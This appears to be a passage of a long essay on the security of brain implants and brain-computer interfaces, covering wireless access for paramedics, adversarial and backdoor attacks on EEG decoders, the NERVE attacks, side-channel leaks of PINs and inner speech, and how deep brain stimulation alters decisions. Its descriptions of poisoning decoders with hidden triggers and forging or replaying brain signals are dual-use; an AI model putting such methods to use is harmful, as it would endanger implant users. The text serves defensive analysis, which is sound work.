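However, the record is not fully reassuring, because an attack might not leave clear evidence. If a pacemaker or stimulator accepts a command without checking who sent it, an investigator can't tell from the command whether it came from a doctor. If an attack made a patient suddenly worse, the cause might look like a failing battery or a progressing disease. Siddiqi and colleagues note that research on implant security has mostly neglected ways to prove who issued a command. So the lack of confirmed cases is good evidence that attacks are uncommon, but it only weakly suggests that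 none has happened.

Attackers have reached the companies that make implants. In August 2026 a cyberattack on Boston Scientific, which makes heart implants and neurostimulators, disrupted its ability to process and ship orders around the world (Kovacs, 2026, *Cyberattack Causes Global Disruption at Boston Scientific*). The company was still determining the full scope when it reported the attack to investors (Zipp, 2026, *Boston Scientific’s ordering, shipping disrupted in cyberattack*). In a later revision of its bulletin on the home monitor, Medtronic (2025) refers to a separate incident in which someone gained unauthorised access to its systems. Neither incident was an attack on an implant, and an ordinary criminal has more reason to attack a company's computers than one patient's implant. But a patient whose stimulator needs replacing depends on the manufacturer being able to ship one.

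### Letting paramedics in and keeping strangers out

An implant's wireless link is hard to lock because more than one hospital may need to use it. Suppose a woman with an implant collapses while travelling abroad and can't give the emergency staff a password. If the implant accepts only programming devices on an approved list, the staff can't adjust it or turn it off. Accepting every programming device would let them do so, but it would also let a stranger with such a device do the same.

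Denning, Kohno and Fu (2008) call the two extremes closed and open access in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*, and consider several simple compromises insufficient. If the patient carries a key and loses it, no one can access the implant. Credentials issued case by case do not help staff who need access immediately. Requiring the programming device to be close to the patient gives little protection in a crowd.

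Alerts tell the patient that someone is accessing the implant without blocking that access, so they can never lock out a doctor. Halperin and colleagues built a prototype that sounds when a security-sensitive event occurs and is powered by the radio signal instead of the implant's battery. Alerts can also expose someone misusing a genuine programmer, whom a check on the equipment might let through. But an alert doesn't stop an attack, and an unconscious or sleeping patient may not notice it. Denning and colleagues therefore list alerts among the insufficient measures.

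Access by touch offers more protection. In the design by Marin and colleagues, the stimulator generates a secret key from a signal in the patient's body and passes it to the programmer through a separate channel that outsiders can't easily overhear. The two devices then use the key to encrypt that session. Any programmer that "can touch the patient's skin for a few seconds" gets access, according to the study as quoted by Boing Boing (2018). An emergency doctor is touching the patient anyway, so the delay hardly matters. The design blocks an attacker across the room, but not one who can touch a sleeping or incapacitated patient.

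Some other schemes let the implant and the programmer each measure the patient's heartbeat and connect if the readings match. Pacemakers already measure heartbeat, but Siddiqi and colleagues warn that a neurostimulator would need substantial changes to do the same.

Denning and colleagues proposed that patients wear a device called a cloaker. While the cloaker is present, the implant accepts only approved programmers. When emergency staff take it off, the implant accepts any programmer. The cloaker handles the heavy cryptography, which spares the implant's battery, and the patient can recharge the cloaker. But the patient has to wear it all the time, and staff have to be able to find and remove it. Denning and colleagues asked what would happen if the patient's wrist were trapped in a car. They considered adding a pulse sensor, which might let the cloaker detect an emergency. They had tested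 the cloaker only in a small software simulation.

Battery life limits all of these designs. *Towards Realistic Battery-DoS Protection of Implantable Medical Devices* (2019) puts the typical life of an implant at around a decade. Every security check that runs on the battery drains it a little, even when the check refuses access. An attacker can therefore drain the battery by repeatedly requesting access and being refused. The prototypes by Halperin and colleagues avoid this by drawing power for the check from the requesting device, so the implant uses no battery power until it has authenticated that device.

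IMDfence, a security system that Siddiqi and colleagues designed, adds less than 7% to the implant's energy use and less than 14 milliseconds of delay. Each doctor, nurse or paramedic has a smart card that identifies them and determines what they may do. A nurse might only read the implant's data, while a physician could change the treatment. The system also keeps evidence of who issued each command, and in an emergency it reduces its services gradually instead of dropping all protection.

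If a battery would otherwise last 10 years, using 7% more energy shortens its life to 10/1.07, or about 9.3 years. The patient would need replacement surgery up to eight months sooner, which is a real but modest drawback. The communication delay is too short for anyone to notice. Given these figures, it is hard to justify leaving a new implant's link unprotected to save power.

Open wireless links don't reliably help paramedics in an emergency, which also weakens the argument for keeping them open. Manufacturers use different programmers, and an ambulance crew will rarely know which implant a patient has, let alone carry equipment for all of them. Siddiqi and colleagues conclude that true emergency access does not exist in commercial implants. An open link still exposes patients to access by strangers. Manufacturers would have to agree on a common secure standard to fix this, because no single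 company can do so by improving its own product.

### What carries over to newer BCIs

These studies and advisories concern stimulators, heart devices, insulin pumps and their accessories, and none of them tested a BCI that decodes speech or movement. The fact that an old defibrillator did not check commands is not evidence that the N1 or the Stentrode has the same flaw, and Siddiqi and colleagues report that leading manufacturers say they have corrected the weaknesses in their products. The man with ALS in the study by Card and colleagues has an implant with no radio, so it cannot be attacked over a radio link, but the computers on his cart may still be vulnerable.

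Older implants show why secrecy about a wireless link is a warning sign. Their manufacturers relied on keeping the workings of the radio links secret, but outside researchers worked them out and found little else protecting the patient. Siddiqi and colleagues found some of the same secrecy in newer pacemakers, heart monitors and neurostimulators that connect to a patient's phone by Bluetooth. The manufacturers add private methods to the published standard and do not disclose exactly how the implant and the phone first establish trust. Neuralink's implant also uses Bluetooth. A buyer should ask whether independent researchers have examined the whole link, and should not accept the use of Bluetooth as an answer.

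Newer BCIs are also exposed for longer. Conexus was vulnerable only while the radio was on, and outside the clinic it was on only briefly. Someone who controls a computer through a wireless implant needs the radio on the whole time. If a heart implant transmits for five minutes a day and a BCI for eight hours, the BCI is open to a nearby attacker for 96 times as long. A merger that kept a person and an AI in constant contact would leave the link open all the time.

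On the other hand, an attacker can do less to a brain through an implant that only reads, because it delivers no treatment and can't stimulate neurons. The attacker could still alter its data to move the cursor or change the user's words, which may be serious for someone who has no other way to communicate. A drained battery is also a smaller problem if the implant charges wirelessly, since the user loses the interface only until it recharges and doesn't need an operation. The conflict between security and emergency access mostly disappears too. A paramedic has no urgent reason to adjust a cursor decoder, so the manufacturer can restrict the wireless link much more tightly.

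All of these advantages disappear once the implant gains write access. Emergency staff might then need to stop the stimulation quickly, so the manufacturer would have to give them access. A merged person might also depend on the connection in ways that no paramedic could judge. The limits on therapy in Medtronic's clinician apps suggest a partial answer. The implant itself could block any stimulation outside a safe range, whether the command came from an intruder, a careless clinician or the AI. However, someone would have to know what range is safe, which is easier for treating a tremor than for a connection meant to change how a person thinks.

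The programming equipment would change the most. Medtronic could leave the N'Vision without an update partly because it had no network connection, but an AI running in a data centre needs one. Changing only the access term in the N'Vision's score from physical (0.20) to network (0.85) raises E from 0.38 to 1.62 and the score from 6.3 to 7.5. The new score still understates the difference, because an attacker has to get an altered card into one clinic's programmer, while someone who broke into the AI's servers could reach everyone connected to them.

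## Check neural signals, decoders and recordings

Securing an implant's wireless link stops strangers from sending it commands, but it doesn't ensure that the software interprets the person's neural signals correctly or picks up only what they meant to share. Someone who alters the signal on its way to the decoder, or tampers with the decoder, can make the device act on an intention the person never had. Even unaltered recordings can reveal who a person is, and sometimes words they said only in their head.

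Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* and find that security research lags well behind the devices. Much of that research concerns EEG, and the main demonstrations of tampering used EEG recordings and consumer headsets. None involved an implant. The best evidence about private thoughts, however, comes from four people with electrodes in their brains.

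### Small changes that mislead a decoder

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen so that the model gives the wrong output. Its effectiveness depends more on its direction than on its size.

Suppose a simple decoder takes 1,000 measurements, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. A positive total moves the cursor right and a negative one moves it left. The person wants to go right, and the total is 2. Random noise that shifts each measurement up or down by 0.03 mostly cancels out and typically changes the total by about 0.1. But someone who knows the weights can shift every measurement by the same 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the total. The total then falls by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.03, or 3, to −1, and the cursor goes left.

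Real decoders are more complicated but have the same weakness. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested three of them on public EEG recordings of nine people who had imagined four kinds of movement. One decoder, EEGNet, is a small neural network. The other two, CSP and FBCSP, are older statistical methods. Bindra limited how much an attack could change the signal and measured how often each decoder still identified the right movement:

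| Largest change allowed | EEGNet | CSP | FBCSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 59% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 54% | 52% | 56% |
| 0.10 | 48% | 45% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 34% | 25% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 17% | 7% | 18% |
| 1.00 | 3% | Under 1% | 3% |

The sizes apply to signals that software had already processed, so they don't correspond to any particular voltage at the scalp. In the last two rows, the decoders were right less often than the 25% expected from guessing. Noise alone would not cause that, so the attack was replacing the person's choice with a different one.

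These figures need careful interpretation. The decoders were wrong about four times in ten before the attack, making them much less accurate than the best speech implants. The attack also relied on detailed knowledge of each decoder. And because the signals were recordings, no user could notice and correct a mistake, as someone controlling a live cursor can.

Other groups have found methods that are easier or work remotely. In *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) misled decoders on three datasets from different kinds of BCI, using attacks they describe as very easy to carry out. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) used radio waves to inject false brain signals into an EEG device from a distance. They believe they were the first to hack one remotely at the physical level, before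 the signal reaches any software. They also warn that the same interference could lead doctors to misdiagnose a patient from a clinical EEG.

### Backdoors in trained decoders

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, then gives the output the attacker chose. *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that backdoor attacks work on EEG decoders.

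An attacker who uses perturbations has to interfere with each signal, while one who uses a backdoor plants it beforehand, for example by corrupting the data on which a company trains its decoder, and then needs only the trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor. If a decoder is right about 95% of normal signals, and the trigger appears in none of the 10,000 signals in the test set, the company will measure about 95% accuracy with or without the backdoor.

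Backdoor triggers can also resemble the marks that blinks, muscle twitches and interference from mains electricity leave in an EEG, so engineers can't treat every such mark as an attack.

A backdoor in a decoder would affect everyone who uses that decoder. The man with ALS would be the only victim of a backdoor in his cursor and speech decoders, which are trained on his own recordings. Neuralink has trained a decoder on recordings from many participants, though there is no sign that anyone has tampered with it. A company that merged millions of people with one AI would have a very strong reason to use a shared decoder for them.

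Bagley and colleagues recommend that devices accept software only if a verified party has signed it cryptographically. This prevents someone from swapping the decoder on its way to the patient. It doesn't help if the company unknowingly trained the decoder on corrupted data, because the company will still sign it.

### Flaws in headsets and the NERVE attacks

The ordinary software around a decoder also has faults. In *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), Zahra Tarkhani and colleagues reported more than 300 vulnerabilities in consumer headsets from Muse, NeuroSky and OpenBCI. They warned that attackers could obtain users' brainwave data or, at worst, take control of the devices the headset operates. They also proposed a defence that tracks where sensitive data go and restricts which programs may receive them.

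The number is alarming, but it is a total across several products and isn't weighted by severity. These products were wearables, and several cost about as much as good headphones. A medical implant has to pass much stricter review. The variety of places where the faults occurred is still relevant to implants, since an implant that controls a computer also depends on a radio link, an application and a trained model.

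Tarkhani's group returned to the subject in September 2026. The new paper, *NERVE Attacks* (Madhavapeddy, 2026), describes 17 new attacks that are specific to neural devices and sorts the threats into five classes:

- forging a signal that looks like real brain activity
- shifting a real signal slightly in time, so that the decoder misses the informative part
- recording a real signal and replaying it later
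- exploiting unprotected radio links, files and software
- planting backdoors in the decoder

Anil Madhavapeddy, one of the group, explains the main demonstration in *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026). The researchers attacked the BCI game from CYBATHLON 2024, a competition for people who use assistive technology. The game has three tasks: moving a cursor, steering a wheelchair and working an ice machine with a robotic arm. The researchers hijacked all three in about eight seconds, using replayed and artificial signals. In the ice machine task, one misread signal tipped the arm over. The game is a good stand-in for patients' equipment, but Madhavapeddy reports no attack on a patient's own wheelchair or an implant.

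The group also found that generative AI lets non-experts carry out such attacks. Forging a convincing brain signal used to require some knowledge of neuroscience, because the attacker had to know what a real signal looks like. According to Madhavapeddy, a language model can now supply that knowledge and also look for flaws in the software.

Attackers have so far needed both skill and closeness to the patient or their equipment, which is one reason to expect few attacks on implants. AI reduces the skill required, but an attacker still has to be in range to replay a signal over a short-range radio link. If the decoder runs on a server, as it probably would for a person merged with a large AI model, neither requirement offers much protection.

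Madhavapeddy knows of no published protection against some of the attacks, including those that shift the signal in time. He adds that the group's 2022 defence covers only the software around the decoder and does not address weaknesses in the decoder itself.

### Misreadings without an attacker

A decoder can also go wrong by itself because neurons' average firing rates drift over time. A decoder trained on a person's signals on Monday may misread them on Tuesday. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) corrected for drift within a day's session by subtracting each electrode's average activity in every block of trials.

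The ALS patient's daily cursor calibration can correct for drift because he steers towards known targets. If an AI relied on a decoder to learn what someone approves of, the decoder could be checked only against that person's own reports. Without those checks, it could drift for months while the AI kept treating its output as the person's wishes.

Lost electrodes and noise also reduce accuracy. In Bindra's tests, the mildest loss of channels cut EEGNet's accuracy from 59% to 44% and changed 42% of its answers. Strong noise in one frequency band cut accuracy to 28%, barely better than guessing, compared with 34% under the attack at a size of 0.25. Shifting the whole signal in time lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, even at the largest shift. This result is compatible with the timing attacks in the NERVE paper, because an attacker can choose the shift that does the most harm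 to a particular decoder, while Bindra applied fixed shifts.

A manufacturer might answer all this with a robustness certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee about how a model responds to small changes. The kind that Bindra examined has the form

‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ L × ε, whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the signal, δ is the change to it, ε is the largest change allowed, and m(x) is the decoder's scores for the possible movements. L is a number calculated from the model. If the signal changes by no more than ε, the scores change by at most L times as much as the signal does.

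EEGNet passed this check for all nine people at every size tested, including the one at which its accuracy fell to 3%. The guarantee held throughout, but it only limits how far the scores can move, and the decoder's choice can change well within that limit. Suppose the left hand scores 2.0 and the right hand 1.6, with L at 20 and ε at 0.1. The guarantee allows the scores to move by 2, but a shift of 0.4 is enough to make them equal.

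To protect the decoder's decision, a certificate would have to show that the winning score's lead is too large for the permitted movement to overturn. In Bindra's tests, the lead had to exceed about √2 × L × ε, or 2.8 in this example. No signal met that condition at any ε above zero. This stricter check therefore gave only a weak warning, because the estimate of L is so conservative that a robust decoder could fail too. A buyer offered a certificate should ask whether it covers the decoder's choice or only its scores, and for what share of real signals.

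Bindra describes the gap between certificate and performance as independent of the type of decoder. That goes further than the evidence, since the two older decoders had no certificate. Their results show only that the loss of accuracy isn't limited to neural networks.

### Guessing secrets with a gaming headset

The other failure is disclosure, where the device reads the person correctly but picks up more than it should. In the first well-known demonstration, *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) asked whether an app for a gaming headset could extract information that its user had not chosen to reveal.

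They relied on the P300, a change in the EEG about 300 milliseconds after someone sees something that stands out or is meaningful to them. People produce a larger P300 for their own name than for a stranger's. An app that shows a series of pictures and records the response to each can therefore estimate which one the user recognises. At the time, apps for these headsets could read the raw signal and display anything on the screen, so a malicious developer could do this without breaking in.

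Martinovic and colleagues tested 28 computer science students, after excluding two because the headset's batteries were low. In experiments lasting about 90 seconds each, the students watched numbers, months, bank cards, cash machines, faces and maps flash past. The software's first guess at the first digit of a PIN was right for about 20% of students, compared with 10% by chance. Its first guess at month of birth was right for almost 60%, compared with 8% by chance.

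They summarised the leak as a reduction in entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer:

r = 100 × (1 − H / log2 K),

where K is the number of possible answers and H is the attacker's remaining uncertainty in bits. The most accurate method reduced it by roughly 15% to 40%. Month of birth was the best case, at 43%. Twelve equally likely months carry 3.6 bits, so about 2 bits remained, as if the attacker had narrowed twelve months down to four. A reduction of 15% on a single digit is much less impressive, since it leaves the equivalent of seven digits out of ten.

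The attack was easier than it would be in real life because the students sat still, had chosen the PIN only for the experiment, and, in the map test, counted how often their own neighbourhood lit up. An early attempt with bank logos failed because the students recognised all of them. Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018), in *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*, later confirmed that an attacker can recover part of a PIN with high probability, but a complete PIN proved much harder. Watching someone type is still a better way to steal a PIN. The lasting contribution of this work is its method, in which the attacker controls what the person sees and records how they respond. An AI that worked with someone all day would also control much of what they saw.

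### Inner speech and a mental password

People who already have speech implants have more reason to worry about their private thoughts. Today's speech decoders take their signals from motor areas, and Kunz and colleagues found that these signals are only partly separate from silent thoughts.

The study involved four people with electrodes in the motor cortex. Three have ALS, including the man who uses his implant at home, and the fourth had a stroke. One of the four can move only his eyes. When the participants said words silently to themselves, some of the areas that control speech produced a weaker version of the pattern for saying the same words aloud. Listening and silent reading had the same effect. Software choosing among seven words identified one woman's inner speech 73% of the time, compared with 98% when she tried to speak and 14% by chance.

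Three participants then used inner speech to produce whole sentences in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. Two of them also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, where the error rate was between 26% and 54%. The participants preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also did better than chance at reading inner speech, so a device may pick up silent words even if nobody designed it to.

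Participants in those tests had been asked to use inner speech, so Kunz and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could detect private inner speech that nobody had asked for. One woman memorised sequences of three arrows and then reproduced them with a joystick, which many people do by repeating "up, right, up" to themselves. Nobody told her to do this, but the decoder could identify the directions better than chance. It couldn't when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she saw the same kind of sequence as a line drawing, which people tend to remember as a picture. In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers rose as they counted.

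Nobody has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. When the researchers asked participants to think about a favourite quotation or food, the decoder produced more words than when they cleared their minds, but most of its sentences were gibberish. The study included only four people, and people differ in how much they think in words.

Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. First, they trained the decoder on examples of inner speech labelled as silence. It then ignored inner speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before, though they tested this only on recorded data. Second, they made the system decode inner speech only after the user silently said a keyword. In live tests with one woman, it detected the keyword with 98.75% accuracy.

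That figure is one mistake in 80 trials, and the researchers' margin of error runs from 93.2% to almost 100%. If a user has 1,000 stretches of private inner speech in a day and the lock opens wrongly on 1% of them, ten would leak. If the true rate were 6%, which the margin allows, 60 would leak. The study does not give separate rates for opening the lock wrongly and for failing to open it, so either figure could be too high.

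The first safeguard may also have a weakness. Decoders distinguish attempted speech from inner speech partly by a difference in the average level of neural activity, but average levels drift over time. The researchers had to mix the two kinds of speech within the same session to be sure that the difference was not caused by drift. A decoder that doesn't correct for drift might therefore keep thoughts private less reliably in the evening than in the morning.

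Both safeguards protect against accidents. They control the decoder's output, but the electrodes keep recording, and anyone who obtains the raw data can run a different decoder without the lock. A merger would also make the password harder to keep using. Musk wants an AI so close that its ideas feel like the user's own, and that kind of exchange would be difficult if the user had to unlock it each time.

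### What stored recordings may reveal later

People who agree to let a company keep their neural recordings can't know what future software will find in them. Bagley and colleagues compare this to a known problem in cryptography, in which spies collect encrypted messages that they can't read and wait for computers that can decrypt them. Neural recordings can similarly reveal more as decoders improve. They cite a study that identified more than 50 kinds of mental process from brain scans that other researchers had archived for unrelated purposes, a use the people scanned could not have foreseen.

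Removing names from brain recordings offers less protection than removing them from most medical records, because brain activity differs between people in ways that stay fairly stable. Bindra trained a model to recognise emotions in the EEG of 15 people, then tested whether its internal representation also revealed who they were. It identified the right person 48% of the time in recordings from a different session, compared with 7% by chance. When Bindra scrambled the identity labels, accuracy fell to chance.

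Removing the 12 features of the representation that best distinguished the participants cut recognition of individuals by 18 percentage points, with no loss of accuracy on emotions. Recognition of individuals was still about 30%, more than four times chance. Picking one person out of a million would be far harder than picking one out of 15. But as Bagley and colleagues point out, people can't change the pattern of their brain activity the way they can change a stolen password.

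They advise companies to collect as little data as possible and to base how long they keep it on what decoders might be able to do over that whole period, not on what decoders can do today. Few companies have a commercial reason to follow this advice. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* describes a 2024 analysis of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies, which found that nearly all had complete control over their users' data and most could sell it. Some places now have laws on neural data, but critics think these laws focus too much on the raw recordings.

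Merger would greatly enlarge the archive of neural recordings. Someone who stayed connected for 16 waking hours a day would produce about 5,800 hours of recordings a year. In nine years, that one person would exceed the 50,000 hours that Neuralink has used from all its participants. Keeping the recordings would help the AI interpret new ones. If the person disconnected after a decade, neither they nor the company could fully describe what the stored recordings contained.

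### When the AI serves a false picture of the person

Suppose a man's AI manages his money and acts on his wishes as reported by his implant. A cousin asks him for a large loan. He decides to refuse, but someone has altered the signal, and the AI receives a clear approval. It sells what it must to raise the cash and sends the money before the bank closes. The AI has the right goal, to do what he wants, and a more capable AI would only have sent the money sooner.

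The same thing could happen without a criminal. If the man silently said "yes, I'll pay" while imagining how the conversation might go, a decoder that failed to distinguish inner speech from a command might pass it on, which would both leak a private thought and give a false instruction.

One can fit this into the sum for an AI that learns from a person's reactions. The score from the brain was S = V + E, where V is how good the outcome really is by the person's standards and E is everything else that moves the signal. Tampering adds another term:

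S = V + E + A.

An AI that treats the neural signal S as evidence can learn to allow for effects in E, such as tiredness or mood, because they follow patterns it can study. But the attacker chooses A, and can make it look exactly like a change in V. The more the AI trusts the neural signal over what the person says and does, the more an attacker gains by changing it.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to the risk of a backdoor in a decoder. If a decoder misreads 1% of 1,000 instructions at random, most of the ten mistakes will be trivial, because most instructions are. An attacker with a backdoor needs only one mistake and can save it for an important instruction, such as one about a loan. If the decoder made no other mistakes, it would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99% for the decoder with random errors.

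An advocate of merger could reply that people misunderstand each other constantly, and that a good assistant checks before doing anything drastic. That's right, but the check must not rely on the decoder that may be at fault. If the AI asks "Did you mean to lend the money?" and reads the answer from the same implant, the attacker can alter that answer too. The man could confirm with his voice, his hand or, if he is paralysed, his eyes. For decisions that matter, the person and the AI would then be communicating through the body again, at about the speed that merger was supposed to improve on.

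## Find out what stimulation can change in a person

In the example of the cousin's loan, the man's wishes stayed the same and only the AI's picture of them was false. A device that can stimulate the brain might change the wishes themselves. The best evidence on this comes from deep brain stimulation (DBS). *Brainjacking*, a 2016 review by Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, reports that more than 100,000 people had received DBS by then. Most had it to help them move, but in some it also changed their mood, impulses or decision-making.

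### The brain's brake on hasty choices

Stimulation for Parkinson's disease usually targets the subthalamic nucleus, which helps the brain hold back an action. The nucleus belongs to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that receive signals from across the cortex and send back a much simpler signal. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) explains that the prefrontal cortex can activate the nucleus through a fast, direct connection when a situation is confusing or something unexpected happens. The nucleus then suppresses activity elsewhere, which delays the action and gives the person longer to choose.

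DBS seems to work partly by disrupting the signals that pass through the nucleus, much as a small, temporary injury would. This eases slowness and stiffness, but it can also weaken the brake. The nucleus is tiny, and its movement areas overlap with areas connected to the prefrontal cortex, so a slightly misplaced electrode or stimulation that spreads too far can affect mood or self-control as well as movement. Herz and colleagues doubt that perfect placement would prevent this, because deciding and moving depend on the same circuits. In their example, a fox has to decide when to attack while it is already stalking a hare.

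The best-known experiment on this, *Hold your horses* (Frank, Samanta and colleagues, 2007), compared patients' choices with stimulation on and off, and with and without medication. People normally slow down when two options look almost equally good, but the patients sped up when stimulation was on. Medication did not affect this haste, though it made patients worse at learning from bad outcomes.

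A standard model of decision-making helps to explain the result. In the model, a person gathers evidence about two options until the balance in favour of one of them reaches a threshold, a. If v measures how clearly the evidence favours the better option, and the random noise in the evidence has a strength of 1, the chance of choosing correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)),

and the average time spent deliberating is (a/v) × tanh(av). A higher threshold makes decisions slower and more accurate.

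Suppose someone uses a threshold of 0.5 for easy choices and raises it to 1 for hard ones. They get 95% of easy choices right, where v is 3, and 88% of hard ones, where v is 1. If stimulation keeps the threshold at 0.5, they take less than a third as long over hard choices but get only 73% of them right. Their easy choices are as good as before, so a friend might notice nothing wrong.

Later experiments support this account. Herz and colleagues describe one in which patients judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right while their stimulators switched on and off in short bursts. The patients raised their threshold for difficult judgements unless a burst fell within a particular tenth of a second during deliberation. This timing makes it unlikely that they decided faster merely because stimulation had relieved their symptoms, a possibility that is harder to rule out when comparing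 whole sessions with stimulation on and off.

The evidence from whole sessions is more mixed. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* covers four studies of hard choices, with 65 patients in total. Two of the studies found that stimulation made patients significantly more impulsive, and the other two did not.

The effect may also be confined to quick responses. In *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus increase motor, but not reflection and cognitive impulsivity* (2024), 20 patients took three tests with and without each treatment. The two treatments together made them more likely to act too soon. Neither treatment changed how much evidence they gathered before reaching a conclusion, or how willing they were to wait for a larger reward. These results are more reassuring for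 someone who spends ten minutes reviewing an AI's plan than for someone who has one second to stop a robot.

### Gambling, mania and medication

Up to about a quarter of people who take medication for Parkinson's disease develop an impulse-control disorder, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. Herz and colleagues report that these disorders mostly improve after surgery, although one might expect them to become more common if stimulation makes people hasty.

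Researchers attribute gambling in Parkinson's patients mainly to their medication, which replaces or imitates dopamine, a chemical messenger the patients lack. The medication makes them give more weight to possible gains and less to possible losses. Brain stimulation makes patients deliberate for less time but doesn't make them keener on risk, so the typical harm is that a patient with poor balance stands up too quickly. Because stimulation also improves movement, doctors can reduce the medication, and the gambling often stops.

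This is probably right about the main cause, but it doesn't rule out stimulation as a contributing one. Some patients develop an impulse-control disorder for the first time after surgery. Pycroft and colleagues cite case reports in which gambling, hypersexuality and mania depended on which of the electrode's contacts was active.

Comparing patients before and after surgery cannot show how much each treatment contributes, because stimulation begins at about the time the medication dose is reduced. Suppose 25 patients in 100 have a disorder before surgery. Lower doses cure 15 of them, and stimulation causes three new cases. The clinic will record a fall from 25 cases to 13, so surgery will appear only to have helped, although stimulation harmed three people.

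Rates of mania are harder to estimate. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus in Parkinson's disease* (de Almeida Lellis, Menacho Herbas and da Silva, 2024) reviewed 11 studies. Two reported mania on its own, and five found depression to be the most frequent psychiatric problem. These are counts of studies, so they don't measure how likely a patient is to develop either condition. The best evidence that stimulation can cause mania comes from individual patients whose mood changes when a doctor adjusts the device.

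### The man who chose mania

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes one such patient, a 62-year-old man who had received a stimulator for advanced Parkinson's disease three years earlier. He had become manic, and a mood-stabilising drug did not help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions.

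When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his movement became so poor that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that kept his mind clear and let him move adequately. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well.

The doctors considered him competent when he was not being stimulated, so they relied on the choice he made in that state. He chose stimulation and admission to a psychiatric hospital, and was legally committed there as he wished.

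If they had relied on his answer with the stimulator on, the stimulation would have influenced the decision about whether to continue it. A manic person may feel wonderful and see nothing to treat. But he was also under pressure with the stimulator off, because he was bedridden, and anyone in that position might accept a lot to move again. A reason to trust the answer he gave then is that he could understand and weigh both options, which he could not do while manic.

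Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, use the case to separate two effects of stimulation. It can change whether a patient is capable of deciding, as it did here, or which option a capable patient prefers, which is easier to miss. They imagine a woman called Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and learns that she has bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove it. She passes the legal test of capacity both times, so a doctor who tested her only once would have no reason to suspect the device.

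Meier and D'Sa therefore propose asking such patients twice, once with stimulation on and once with it off. If the answers agree, doctors can treat the preference as unaffected by the stimulation. If they differ, doctors have to work out which answer to trust. "Off" is not always the better state, because some people with epilepsy may need their stimulator on to think clearly enough to decide.

The double check is possible because most effects of DBS fade within hours of switching it off. However, the electrodes leave scars, and long use may cause small lasting changes in the brain. Switching it off also doesn't undo what the person did while it was on. The man's insight returned when his doctors adjusted the device, but he was still in debt.

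If a device can affect mood, connected users' statements that they are happy and want to stay connected are weak evidence of consent. A company offering a merger with write access would need to show that users give the same answer after disconnecting, and that disconnecting does not make them so ill or helpless that they would agree to anything.

### Changing mood on purpose

Doctors who use DBS for depression are trying to change a patient's mood, which is usually a side effect when treating Parkinson's disease. The newest systems for depression work in a closed loop. DeepAxtiv, which a team at Zhejiang University in China unveiled on 24 November 2026, estimates the severity of a patient's symptoms from brain activity and adjusts the stimulation to match. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients in the trial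 responded and five went into remission. Their depression had resisted at least two drugs, and they improved within one to eight weeks.

The team says this beats the international average for DBS in depression, which is about 54% response and 41% remission. But the trial had only six patients. If the true response rate were 54%, all six would still respond in about one in 40 such trials, so the usual 95% confidence interval for six out of six runs from 54% to 100%, which only just reaches the international average. The trial also had no control group, and the team has not published a paper.

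A control group is especially important here because earlier studies without one had results that looked just as good. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a 2026 review, cites a study of a brain region called the subcallosal cingulate in which more than 80% of patients responded after six months. Everyone in that study knew that the stimulator was on. In a blinded trial of the same region with 90 patients, 20% responded to real stimulation and 17% to sham stimulation, and the trial was stopped halfway. In a second blinded trial, with 29 patients and a different target, the rates were 20% and 14%. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, by Krystal, Chang and colleagues, gives the figures for both blinded trials.

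These failures don't prove the treatment is useless, because conventional DBS for depression often takes a year or two to work, so a blinded phase may end too early. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) cites an analysis in which half of 275 patients were long-term responders.

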